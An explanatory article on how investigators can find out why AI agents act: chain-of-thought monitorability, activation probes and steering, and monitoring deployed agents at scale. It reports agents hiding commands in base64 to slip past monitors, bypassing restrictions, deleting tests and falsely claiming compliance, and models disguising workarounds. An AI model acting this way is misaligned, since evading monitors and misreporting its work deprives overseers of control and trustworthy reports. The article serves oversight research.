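$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72. One that raises an alarm every time catches everything, clears nothing and scores 0.

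In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Across two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one's performance while being easier to monitor, but this took more computing, which OpenAI's researchers call a "monitorability tax". However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user.

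Other developers have begun to use these tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash, which was chosen partly because it exposes its full chain of thought. The two scored about the same on the process tasks. Such comparisons require full reasoning, so they exclude the many models that return only summaries to outsiders.

### Asking the agent afterwards

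The December study also questioned models after they had answered. It kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the context and added a question, such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their replies but reveal more in the chain of thought, and calls the results preliminary.

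For the shop, this would mean asking the agent whether the note had affected the payment. If the agent's provider withholds raw reasoning, the shop gets only the reply, which is less useful than the reasoning. The question is also leading, since it reveals what the investigator suspects. The shop should ask the same question after replays in which the note could not have mattered, for example because a manager had already ordered the payment. If the agent blames the note there too, its answer about the original run is very weak evidence.

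### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

Bürger and colleagues tested the argument that reasoning becomes monitorable once the model needs it. They chose tasks that the models could rarely solve without reasoning. In one, a model had to pick among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time from the prompt and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought with the fact and up to 2,000 without it.

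Let $p_1$ be the rate of correct answers with the fact and $p_0$ the rate without it. The share of correct answers that must owe something to the fact is at least

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, then $R = 0.2$, so at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on the patient's sex. The true share could be higher, because the fact may also have helped in cases the model could have solved without it. If the reasoning gives the fact as a reason in a share $\pi$ of the correct answers, the monitorability score is

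$$M = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

A score below 1 means that the text names the fact less often than the fact must have mattered.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24%. The scores for both were close to zero. These figures cover only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, so it could not have been justifying an answer it already had. The models often copied the patient's details at the start, and the researchers' judge rightly didn't count that as a reason.

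In a second experiment, the researchers tested how the facts had their effect. They took reasoning written without a fact, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact into the prompt. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the effect must therefore have come from the facts changing what the model wrote before that point.

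The refund note could work in the same way, by making the model more likely to write "so the refund is allowed", a sentence that could then lead to the payment. An investigator could test the sentence's effect with a method such as *Project Ariadne* (2026), which replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there. If the agent refused the refund after reading "so the refund is not allowed", the test would show that the payment depended on the sentence, but not what had led the model to write it.

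The results are limited because the largest model had 31 billion parameters, the tasks were harmless, and the method provides no information about any single response. It also can't identify facts that had no influence, so a model could get a perfect score by calling everything important. Bürger and colleagues still expect reasoning to be monitorable when a behaviour requires enough computation devoted to it. This is consistent with both 2025 results, since planning to defeat a test suite may require that much computation, while being influenced by a patient's sex or a one-line note may not.

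### Reasoning spread over many cycles

Most of this evidence comes from single questions. An agent writes new reasoning in each cycle, so it has more chances to mention something revealing. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) studied agents that carried out a covert side task alongside their main one. For a model that the researchers had trained to be more controllable, monitorability was generally higher in longer runs. But in one run, the visible reasoning covered only the main task while a tool call carried out the side task. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing words with actions, which would catch such an omission if an investigator did it in every cycle.

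Longer reasoning helps only if it gives the agent another chance to mention the missing influence. The refund agent read the note in cycle 3 and paid in cycle 4, so it could have mentioned the note in only one block of reasoning.

Written reasoning can also be better evidence of what an agent noticed than of why it acted. *Mind the GAP* proposes flagging runs in which the agent names a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. The text shows that the agent recognised the risk, but not why it went ahead. Similarly, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) finds that an outdated memory can still affect an agent's answer when the agent recognises the newer one. Even if the refund agent had written "I'll ignore the old note and follow the policy", the shop could not have ruled out that the note influenced it.

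### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives results from the December 2025 test suite, with some additions. Averaged across the tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything the agent produced generally did worse too.

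Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI's researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments, but not on tests of destructive actions or on health queries involving a patient's opinion. In those two cases, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what the system card calls an "independent-looking rationale" in its reasoning, and the refund agent's sentence could be one too.

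On coding tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a constraint, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, whereas Sol had more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says that Astra's wording is more ambiguous, but does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. A monitor looking for an open statement of intent could miss such a workaround.

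Monitors that saw only actions and outputs, however, did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers to the health queries more often cited the patient's opinion. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed this evidence. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so lower monitorability does not mean more misbehaviour. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to.

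AISI's tests suggest why Astra can manage with less written reasoning. Without writing any, it could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol could do the same only for problems that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. If the difference is even partly real, it weakens the working-memory argument, because Astra can do more before it has to write anything down. AISI found Astra's raw reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with preliminary signs that it becomes harder to read in later turns of a long task. AISI did not manage to complete any tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, so nobody outside OpenAI has established how far the decline extends to long runs.

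OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading of the chain of thought did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its own reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause it either. The architecture still worries some safety experts. Astra's looped Transformers can pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, which allows more computation without more writing. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that their main fear was the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

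### Watson and reconstructed reasoning

Some agents act without writing any reasoning. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) use *Watson* to try to supply the reasoning afterwards. A second agent, with the same model and settings, receives the original prompt and output and writes text that leads from one to the other. Models trained to fill in the middle of a passage can do this directly. With other models, Watson asks for step-by-step reasoning several times and keeps the attempts that reach the original output.

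Watson then checks its reconstructions. It masks one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the output tokens change, to estimate which parts mattered. An LLM judge discards reconstructions that focus on unimportant parts, and another LLM summarises the ideas that recur in the rest.

A developer tried this on two failures of AutoCodeRover, an agent that repairs software. In one, the reconstructions repeatedly referred to a test file. The developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, and the agent found the right place. In the other, the reconstructions never mentioned a method named in the bug report. A hint to focus on that method instead of the example folder also worked.

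Both reconstructions helped someone fix a problem, but they are weak evidence about what had happened inside the model. The hints would probably have helped whatever had caused the problem, because they ruled out wrong locations and, in the second case, named the right method. LivePlan's advice to coding agents raised the same difficulty.

Rombaut and colleagues also used the reconstructions automatically on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, by turning them into hints for a second attempt. They compared these with hints based only on the first answer. The averages over three runs of 374 questions are:

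| Way of reconstructing | Hints from the answer alone | Hints from Watson as well |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the middle | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| Repeated reasoning | 64.3% | 65.0% |

With each method, Watson's hints did worse in one of the three runs. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and even a large difference would show only that the reconstructions were useful, not that they were true.

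Rombaut and colleagues say that the steps "could have led" to the output, but they also make the stronger claim that the summary reflects the agent's "most likely decision path". The second agent knows the answer before it starts, and how often it produces an explanation depends on how natural that explanation is to write. For the refund, most reconstructions would probably cite the policy, because it is a respectable reason to pay a customer. If a few cited the note, the summary might drop them as uncommon.

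The masking check would not reliably correct this, because it masks only one part at a time. When either of two causes is enough on its own, as in the replays, the check could rate both as unimportant.

### How much the refund agent's sentence is worth

Many researchers consider written reasoning among the best evidence available of why an agent acted, even though they accept that it is unfaithful in places. OpenAI's researchers argue that chain-of-thought monitoring may be one of the few ways to supervise very capable models. The coding results support this argument, because a monitor that read the reasoning caught cheating that the actions alone did not reveal. The argument is strongest for behaviour that takes planning, because the model needs to write out its reasoning to plan.

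Sceptics worry that people trust reasoning more than they should because they can read it. Barez, Wu and colleagues make the point in the title of their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. OpenAI has said that it would lose confidence in its monitors if the decline continued. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* criticises that position and argues that the existing evidence should already reduce OpenAI's confidence. It adds that a task may require written reasoning without requiring any sentence that reveals its purpose. The thyroid experiments support this last point, because the models needed their reasoning but still left out facts that had influenced it.

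I would put the dividing line between what a chain of thought includes and what it leaves out.

A reason that appears in the text and is supported by other evidence deserves real weight. The refund agent cited the policy, and the replays showed that the policy alone usually led to payment, so the policy probably played a part. The missing note is much harder to interpret. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) sets out rules for judging whether an agent acted on a memory. Under those rules, the judge would leave the answer blank in such a case and name the competing source, which here is the policy.

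The shop can work out how much the silence should count. Suppose it starts out thinking that the agent is as likely as not to have relied on the note, and that the agent never cites a note it didn't rely on. If $s$ is the chance that the agent stays silent about a note it did rely on, then

$$P(\text{relied on the note} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

A missing note is much stronger evidence when the agent rarely leaves such notes out. If it leaves out 80% of them, roughly as models did with hints in 2025, the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. If it leaves out 10%, the probability falls from 50% to 9%.

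The replays offer a way to estimate $s$. With the policy corrected to 30 days, the agent paid in 17 of 20 runs, and with the note gone as well it paid in 2 of 20. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues use,

$$R = \frac{0.85 - 0.10}{0.85} \approx 0.88$$

so about 15 of the 17 payments owed something to the note. The shop can read the reasoning in those 17 runs. If only 3 of them give the note as a reason, the monitorability score is 3/15, or 0.2, and the agent's silence in the original run means little. If 15 of them do, the silence starts to count against the note. It still would not be conclusive, because an agent might cite a note when nothing else permits the payment, and leave it out when it has a policy to cite.

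## Evidence from inside the model

In its reasoning, the refund agent never cited the memory note as grounds for the payment, but this is only weak evidence that the note had no influence. If the note did influence the payment, it did so through the numbers the model computed between reading the note in cycle 3 and requesting the payment in cycle 4. Whoever runs the model can look for traces of the note in those numbers, and can also change the numbers to see whether the agent still pays.

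### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, $h$. These are the activations. A probe turns the list into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for "this customer has prior approval", a researcher would collect activations from many conversations with and without that approval, then fit the weights that best separate the two groups.

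A probe finds only what its builder chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each direction is a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most and then name it, so a name such as "unsafe and risky code" is an interpretation and may be too broad.

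Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the model used it. The refund agent's model may well represent that the customer writes in French, even if the agent pays the refund for other reasons. Researchers test whether a concept has an effect by changing the activations. Steering replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the concept's direction. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If the agent's next action changes, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't change it, the concept probably matters to that action.

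If a "prior approval" feature had been active when the refund agent requested the payment, the note would have been present in the computation even though the text left it out. If weakening the feature stopped the payment, the note was necessary. If the agent still paid, the result would be ambiguous, as it was in the replays, because the policy may have been enough by itself.

Activations have an advantage over replays with altered inputs because they record what the model computed in the original run. In principle, they could distinguish an agent that used the note from one that would have used it only if the policy had forbidden the payment. To do this, a researcher would have to measure how much each entry contributed to the tokens that requested the payment. None of the studies below does this for a run with two sufficient causes.

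### Wrong tokens and wrong plans

Aghzal and colleagues divide agent failures into two levels. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something malformed or false, such as a command with a missing bracket. The error is visible in the output, and researchers have traced several such errors to small sets of components inside a model. In a trajectory-level failure, the output is well formed but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing. In one of their examples, an agent was supposed to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com but searched Google and ended up on Wikipedia. The bad refund is also a trajectory-level failure, since the payment request was a valid tool call.

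Their case study tests how well existing tools handle the second kind. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, had to choose from a list of the possible actions on a live web page, for up to ten pages per task. Of its 2,071 actions in 300 runs, 32.6% weren't on the list and were counted as hallucinations. Asked to find a Tesla on the CarMax site, for instance, the model tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, when it could have clicked "Shop".

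The researchers first looked for a faulty component by amplifying parts of the network one at a time and adding noise to others. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but those were gibberish, unlike the plausible search boxes the model hallucinated without intervention. Adjusting several components together did little better. The best combination fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

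Patching showed that the action list influenced the model's choice far more than the task description did, but it did not show which property of the list mattered. The researchers also could not build clean pairs of runs to compare. When they deleted the model's chosen action from the list, the model hallucinated in only 38% of cases. In the rest, it picked another valid action, as Aghzal and colleagues note on their project page. After one step, the two runs were on different pages.

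Probes worked much better. Before the model began writing its answer, a probe could predict a hallucination with an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it gave a random hallucinated case a higher score than a random valid one 80% of the time. Steering with the weights of another probe, at the point where the model starts to name the page element, fixed 85% of hallucinations and spoiled 7% of valid actions. If the tested actions had the same mix of hallucinated and valid cases as the full set, that would cut the hallucination rate from 32.6% to about 10%. But when the researchers changed the action list from JSON (a data format) to a numbered list, steering fixed only 58% of hallucinations, which would leave a rate of about 18%. The probe's weights had evidently captured something about the format as well as the error.

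Aghzal and colleagues interpret the early signal as evidence that the model commits to a plan before it acts. But their probe used activations from the end of the prompt, in the same cycle as the hallucination. The problem was therefore detectable before the model wrote anything, but the result doesn't show whether anything in an earlier cycle caused it. The study provides less evidence about long trajectories than the label "trajectory-level" suggests. Aghzal and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one small model on one type of task.

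They ask for six things that the field lacks:

- benchmarks in which researchers know what triggered each failure;
- ways to attribute a failure to causes spread over several steps;
- comparison runs that remain valid in an environment that changes;
- features learned from agent data, because an existing SAE trained on ordinary text found nothing relevant to the hallucinations;
- ways to track when an agent's plan becomes fixed;
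- tests of whether a mechanism found in a web agent also exists in, say, a coding agent.

Tracking the plan would help most in the refund case, because the shop would want to know whether the agent had decided to pay before it opened the note.

Aghzal and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are not enough, because they show when agents fail but not why, and may miss a rare failure altogether. Another objection is that existing tools will be enough if researchers apply them more carefully. The 85% result supports this objection more than Aghzal and colleagues allow, at least for an agent whose format never changes.

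### Labelling a step by where it leads

The case study's steps were easy to label because an action on a web page is either on the list or not. Most agent steps have no such easy label. Opening the refund policy, for example, was neither a success nor a failure in itself. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) label each step by how runs tend to end from that point.

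They begin by letting the agent finish the task $N$ times from step $t$. The step's reward is the average final score:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_t, e^{(i)})$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the run so far and $e^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th continuation. In the shop's replays, the unchanged agent refused in 1 of 20 runs after asking for the policy. If refusing was the right outcome, the step where it asked for the policy has a reward of 0.05.

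The next question is whether a given reward is low enough to call the step a failure. A statistical method called conformal prediction compares it with the rewards of calibration steps, which researchers have already sorted into successful and failing ones:

$$p_s = \frac{1 + \text{number of successful steps with reward} \le r_t}{1 + \text{number of successful steps}}$$

$$p_f = \frac{1 + \text{number of failing steps with reward} \ge r_t}{1 + \text{number of failing steps}}$$

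Suppose there are 99 calibration steps of each kind and the new step has a reward of 0.2. If only 4 of the successful steps scored that low, $p_s = 5/100 = 0.05$. If 60 of the failing steps scored at least that high, $p_f = 61/100 = 0.61$. Kaur and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1, so this step gets the label "failing". If both values are above the threshold, or both are below it, the step gets no label. The method guarantees that at most 10% of successful steps are labeled "failing", and at most 10% of failing steps "successful", but only if new steps resemble the calibration steps and the original sorting was right.

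The researchers train a separate probe for each layer and each step number to predict the label from the activations at the last token. The weights of each probe give a direction that separates success from failure at that layer and step.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, after training it on expert runs in two simulated worlds that consist entirely of text. ScienceWorld sets school science experiments and ALFWorld sets household chores. The accuracies below cover steps 2 to 10 and the four layers that the paper reports:

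| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds of task | 83% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 50% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | 60% | 95% |

Kaur and colleagues suspect that ALFWorld is harder because it gives a single score at the end, whereas ScienceWorld gives partial credit for subgoals and so makes the step rewards more precise.

There are three reasons to discount these accuracies somewhat. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, as would happen if each probe had only about 20 test cases, and with so few cases 60% accuracy is hard to tell from guessing. The labelling rule also leaves out ambiguous steps, so the probes are tested on the easier ones. The biggest problem is that the probes succeed so early. In ScienceWorld the agent's first step is always to answer "OK" to its instructions, yet every reported probe is 100% accurate at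 step 2, when the agent has barely done anything. The probe may be recognising tasks that this agent usually fails, and a classifier that read only the task description might do as well. The results don't include that comparison. Such a probe could still give a useful early warning, but it wouldn't locate the step where a run went wrong.

Steering tests whether the success direction affects behaviour. Kaur and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between successful and failing runs, then added a small multiple of it once, at step 3, in ScienceWorld. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, which would be about six tasks even if the test covered all 525. In one task that only the steered agent completed, the original agent repeatedly acted as if it held a thermometer it didn't have, while the steered agent followed the instructions in order. Kaur and colleagues call the gain competitive with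 methods that need more resources, but the weakest of those gained 2.8%. They describe the result as preliminary, and it is too small to show that the direction has much influence on what the agent does.

### Falling entropy before a loop

One early warning needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, with no access to activations. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work through a computer's command line and sometimes repeat the same action until they run out of time. They tracked the entropy of the agent's actions, a measure of how unpredictable the next action is:

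$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

If two commands are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits.

The entropy began to fall below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started. To detect this drop during a run, the researchers compare a window of recent values with values from runs that never looped, using a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be lower than another. Methods that search a trace for repeated cycles can detect a loop only after the repetition has begun.

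They also tried two remedies. One makes the model's choice of tokens more random, and the other replaces the history with a summary.

| Model | Runs that looped | With more randomness | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Most loops persisted under both remedies. Duan and colleagues report that summaries did less harm to strong models' task success. Low entropy can also occur when nothing is wrong, since an agent with a clear next step is just as predictable as one that is stuck. The signal is better suited to triggering a check than to explaining a failure. It also wouldn't help with a refund that took four cycles.

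### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that sets the transcripts of agent episodes beside the model's activations. The researchers used SAE features, steering and an activation verbaliser, which is a version of the model trained to take the activations at one token and describe their content in words. The verbaliser can invent details. Anthropic trusts a description more when the same concept recurs over many tokens. The episodes came from early versions of the model:

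| What the agent did | What the transcript said | What the activations suggested | Did an intervention test this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunted for login credentials, finally in another program's memory | The user had objected, "But you did it before!" | Features for data leaks and for unsafe, risky code | Yes, by steering the risky-code feature |
| Wrote a way round a blocked permission setting | The block was right | Features for evasion and secrecy, but descriptions of a legitimate workaround | None reported |
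| Wrote an exploit that disabled itself after running | This would keep file comparisons clean | Features for concealment; "cleanup to avoid detection" | None reported |
| Used forbidden macros and set a variable claiming it hadn't | Nothing about a grader | Descriptions of tricking a grader | No |
| Deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify any | Removing a file differs from modifying it | Worry about grading on about 10% of tokens | No |

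A log would have exposed much of the misconduct. Anyone who compared the macros with the variable could see the false claim, and the agent had called its exploit "sneaky". The activations also suggest possible motives, or the lack of one. In another episode, the agent wrote an overly broad database query that returned the answer to its task. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the query, which supports the view that the leak was an accident. However, features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

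The tools sometimes give different results. In the deleted-test episode, the verbaliser's output repeatedly referred to grading, but no SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned one. That may be right, but the verbaliser could also have picked up the subject from the system prompt, where the model was told that most of its reward came from passing the tests.

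In the steering experiment on the credential hunt, weakening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the agent stop hunting and pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature moderately also reduced the hunting, because the agent more often declared the task unsafe and refused. The feature therefore affects the behaviour, but it is easy to misread, because an alarm based on it couldn't distinguish an agent about to break a rule from one about to decline.

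Anthropic's study of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, is the best supported in the card. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the destructive step and had the model continue each one many times. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as caution, had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher levels of the positive emotions. The correlation and the intervention therefore agree, which is rare in this literature. However, the steering was applied with the same strength at every token, which may put the model in states it seldom reaches without it.

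Evidence from inside the model can also help show whether tests represent real use. In Anthropic's simulated audits, the model showed signs of taking the situation for a test in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so. In internal coding sessions, it showed such signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns. Weakening the representations involved in an earlier version of the model modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. A second measure, a probe for the same awareness, agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

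Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, again reports reckless actions accompanied by internal signs that the model registered them as transgressions. It also adds a test that the April episodes lacked, in which steering against awareness of a grader changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The awareness therefore affected the model's behavior in those tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, further analyzes the model's internals to help judge how far to trust the card's own safety assessment.

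Internal evidence can sometimes help explain why a model has a disposition. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that verbal descriptions of activations helped researchers find the training data responsible. With Mythos Preview, the researchers had trouble linking changes in behaviour to particular features, and searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands sometimes worked better.

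### Access, cost and causes outside the model

The shop can't use any of these methods on a model that a provider hosts. It can use them on an open-weight model, but storing activations is a burden, and the methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. A probe on a layer of 10,000 numbers needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of what running the model takes. Verbal descriptions need by far the most computation. If each one is 50 tokens long and comes from a model as large as the agent's, describing every token takes roughly 50 times as much computation as the original run. When Anthropic measured test awareness, it read only one token per turn, the colon just before the model's reply.

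Even when monitoring takes little compute, people still have a lot to read. Anthropic's system for checking training runs flags a transcript if a chosen feature's peak activation falls in the top 1% of a reference set. If new transcripts resemble that set, each feature will flag about 10,000 in every million, whether or not anything is wrong. Many flagged transcripts are harmless, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction. Anthropic uses Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups before people review the most worrying ones.

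The shop would also have to retest a probe trained on its refund conversations if it later changed the layout of its policy files, because a change no bigger than that weakened steering in the web study.

Reading the activations would not show that the refund was a mistake, because the 30-day rule was never in the model's input. Even a perfect probe for the refund window would return 60 days.

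## Observation of deployed agents at scale

Replays, written reasoning and activations help people examine a run they have already selected. A company whose agents complete millions of runs must also find the runs worth examining and learn whether a bad refund happened once or happens every day. A language model or a simpler program therefore reads every run or a large sample, and people study the resulting counts and alerts.

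### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, read each agent's inputs, tool calls and chain of thought. The more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the remaining 0.1% came mostly from custom or local setups.

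Over five months, the monitor reportedly read tens of millions of trajectories. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. Some agents encoded commands in base64, which hides the readable text, to get past monitors. Others called other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or addressed prompt injections (text meant to hijack a language model) to their users. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

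OpenAI's explanation was that its models are too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of the user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encourages it. One of the people behind the monitoring described the main problem as an obsession with completing the task, or with seeming to. In reply to a reader who objected that this was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to have seen no motives beyond the original task, he agreed that the wording could have been better. He said he meant that the goals seemed myopic, with no sign that the models cared what happened after the task. Wanting to seem finished, unlike wanting only to finish, gives an agent a reason to misreport its work.

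Readers also disagreed about a single transcript. An agent had received hundreds of requests for the time, and began to answer with instructions to delete the folder that holds the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. One reader thought the agent was angry and trying to stop the prompts. Another thought it had correctly concluded that the "user" was a simpler program, and was trying to hijack that program. OpenAI's researcher replied that deleting the keys would hardly stop the requests, and that the text resembled training data about prompt injection. The monitor found the behaviour, but the transcript fitted all of these explanations. Replays with a different repeated question, or with an option to end the conversation, might have helped to distinguish them.

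In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They question whether a 30-minute delay is short enough given how fast agents act, and whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code changes. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for very long tasks had shown failures that earlier evaluations missed. OpenAI's newer monitor follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session while the user checks it.

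### Ninety real alerts and 10,000 false ones

Suppose a monitor reads 10 million trajectories, and 1 in 100,000 contains the behaviour it is looking for. It catches 90% of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The chance that an alert is real is therefore

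$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

At ten minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to find 90 cases. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000.

A second monitor can reduce the number of alerts that reviewers have to check. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones. This works only if the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

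OpenAI's monitor seems much stricter than the one in the example. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of trajectories, which is fewer than 1 in 10,000, so false alarms at that level must have been even rarer. But a stricter threshold usually misses more real cases, and the number of alerts doesn't show how many it missed.

Reviewers can check for missed cases by reading a random sample of trajectories that raised no alert, but the sample must be large. If all $m$ sampled trajectories are clean, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed cases is about $3/m$. Reading 3,000 clean trajectories would only rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, which could still mean 10,000 missed cases in 10 million runs. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need to read 300,000 trajectories and find them all clean.

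The absence of alerts at the highest level needs similar care. If a monitor catches a share $d$ of a behaviour and raises no alert in $n$ runs, the upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

With 10 million runs and $d = 0.9$, the limit is about 1 in 3 million. If agents hide the behaviour so well that the monitor catches only 1% of it, the limit is about 1 in 33,000, or 300 cases among the 10 million runs.

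Developers can estimate $d$ by planting known cases, but this covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything its employees had reported independently, and more. A reader called this a low bar and asked about attacks designed to evade detection. The researcher replied that a model would first have to plan such an attack, and that its reasoning would probably reveal this. He also called adversarial testing of the monitor a high priority. His argument depends on the agent's reasoning being easy to monitor, which is less true of GPT-6 Astra.

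### Monitors that share the agents' blind spots

Another objection was that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself. If the model began to scheme, it might not report its own copies. The researcher accepted the concern and said OpenAI should measure collusion, but still thought the strongest models were the best main monitors. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models. One reader warned that the "mini" versions would be a poor independent check, because OpenAI distils them from the larger models and they may inherit the same misalignment.

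The benefit of a second monitor depends on how many of the first monitor's misses it catches. If two monitors each miss 10 of 100 real cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one case. If they miss the same ten cases, the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed.

Two monitors can miss the same problem without colluding. Neither would be likely to flag the refund run, even if they came from different developers, because the trace doesn't include the current policy.

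### 20,574 sessions with real developers

Designers build monitors to look for problems they already have in mind. Researchers can instead start from users' objections. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects.

Most of the logs (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files, which some developers publish with their code. The other 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions published with the developers' consent. The sessions took place between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used the agent either inside a code editor or from the command line, where they tend to delegate broader tasks.

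Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. GPT-5.4 read each session, with very long agent turns shortened, and proposed 29,896 episodes of misalignment, each of which it had to support with quotations. A second pass by the same model discarded 46% of them, often because they relied on the agent never having done something that it might have done outside the log. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated the completeness of the search for episodes on 30 sessions at 1.77 out of 2.

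An episode can fall into more than one category:

| What went wrong | All | Editor | Command line | Share of episodes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had set | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Rising |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | No consistent change |
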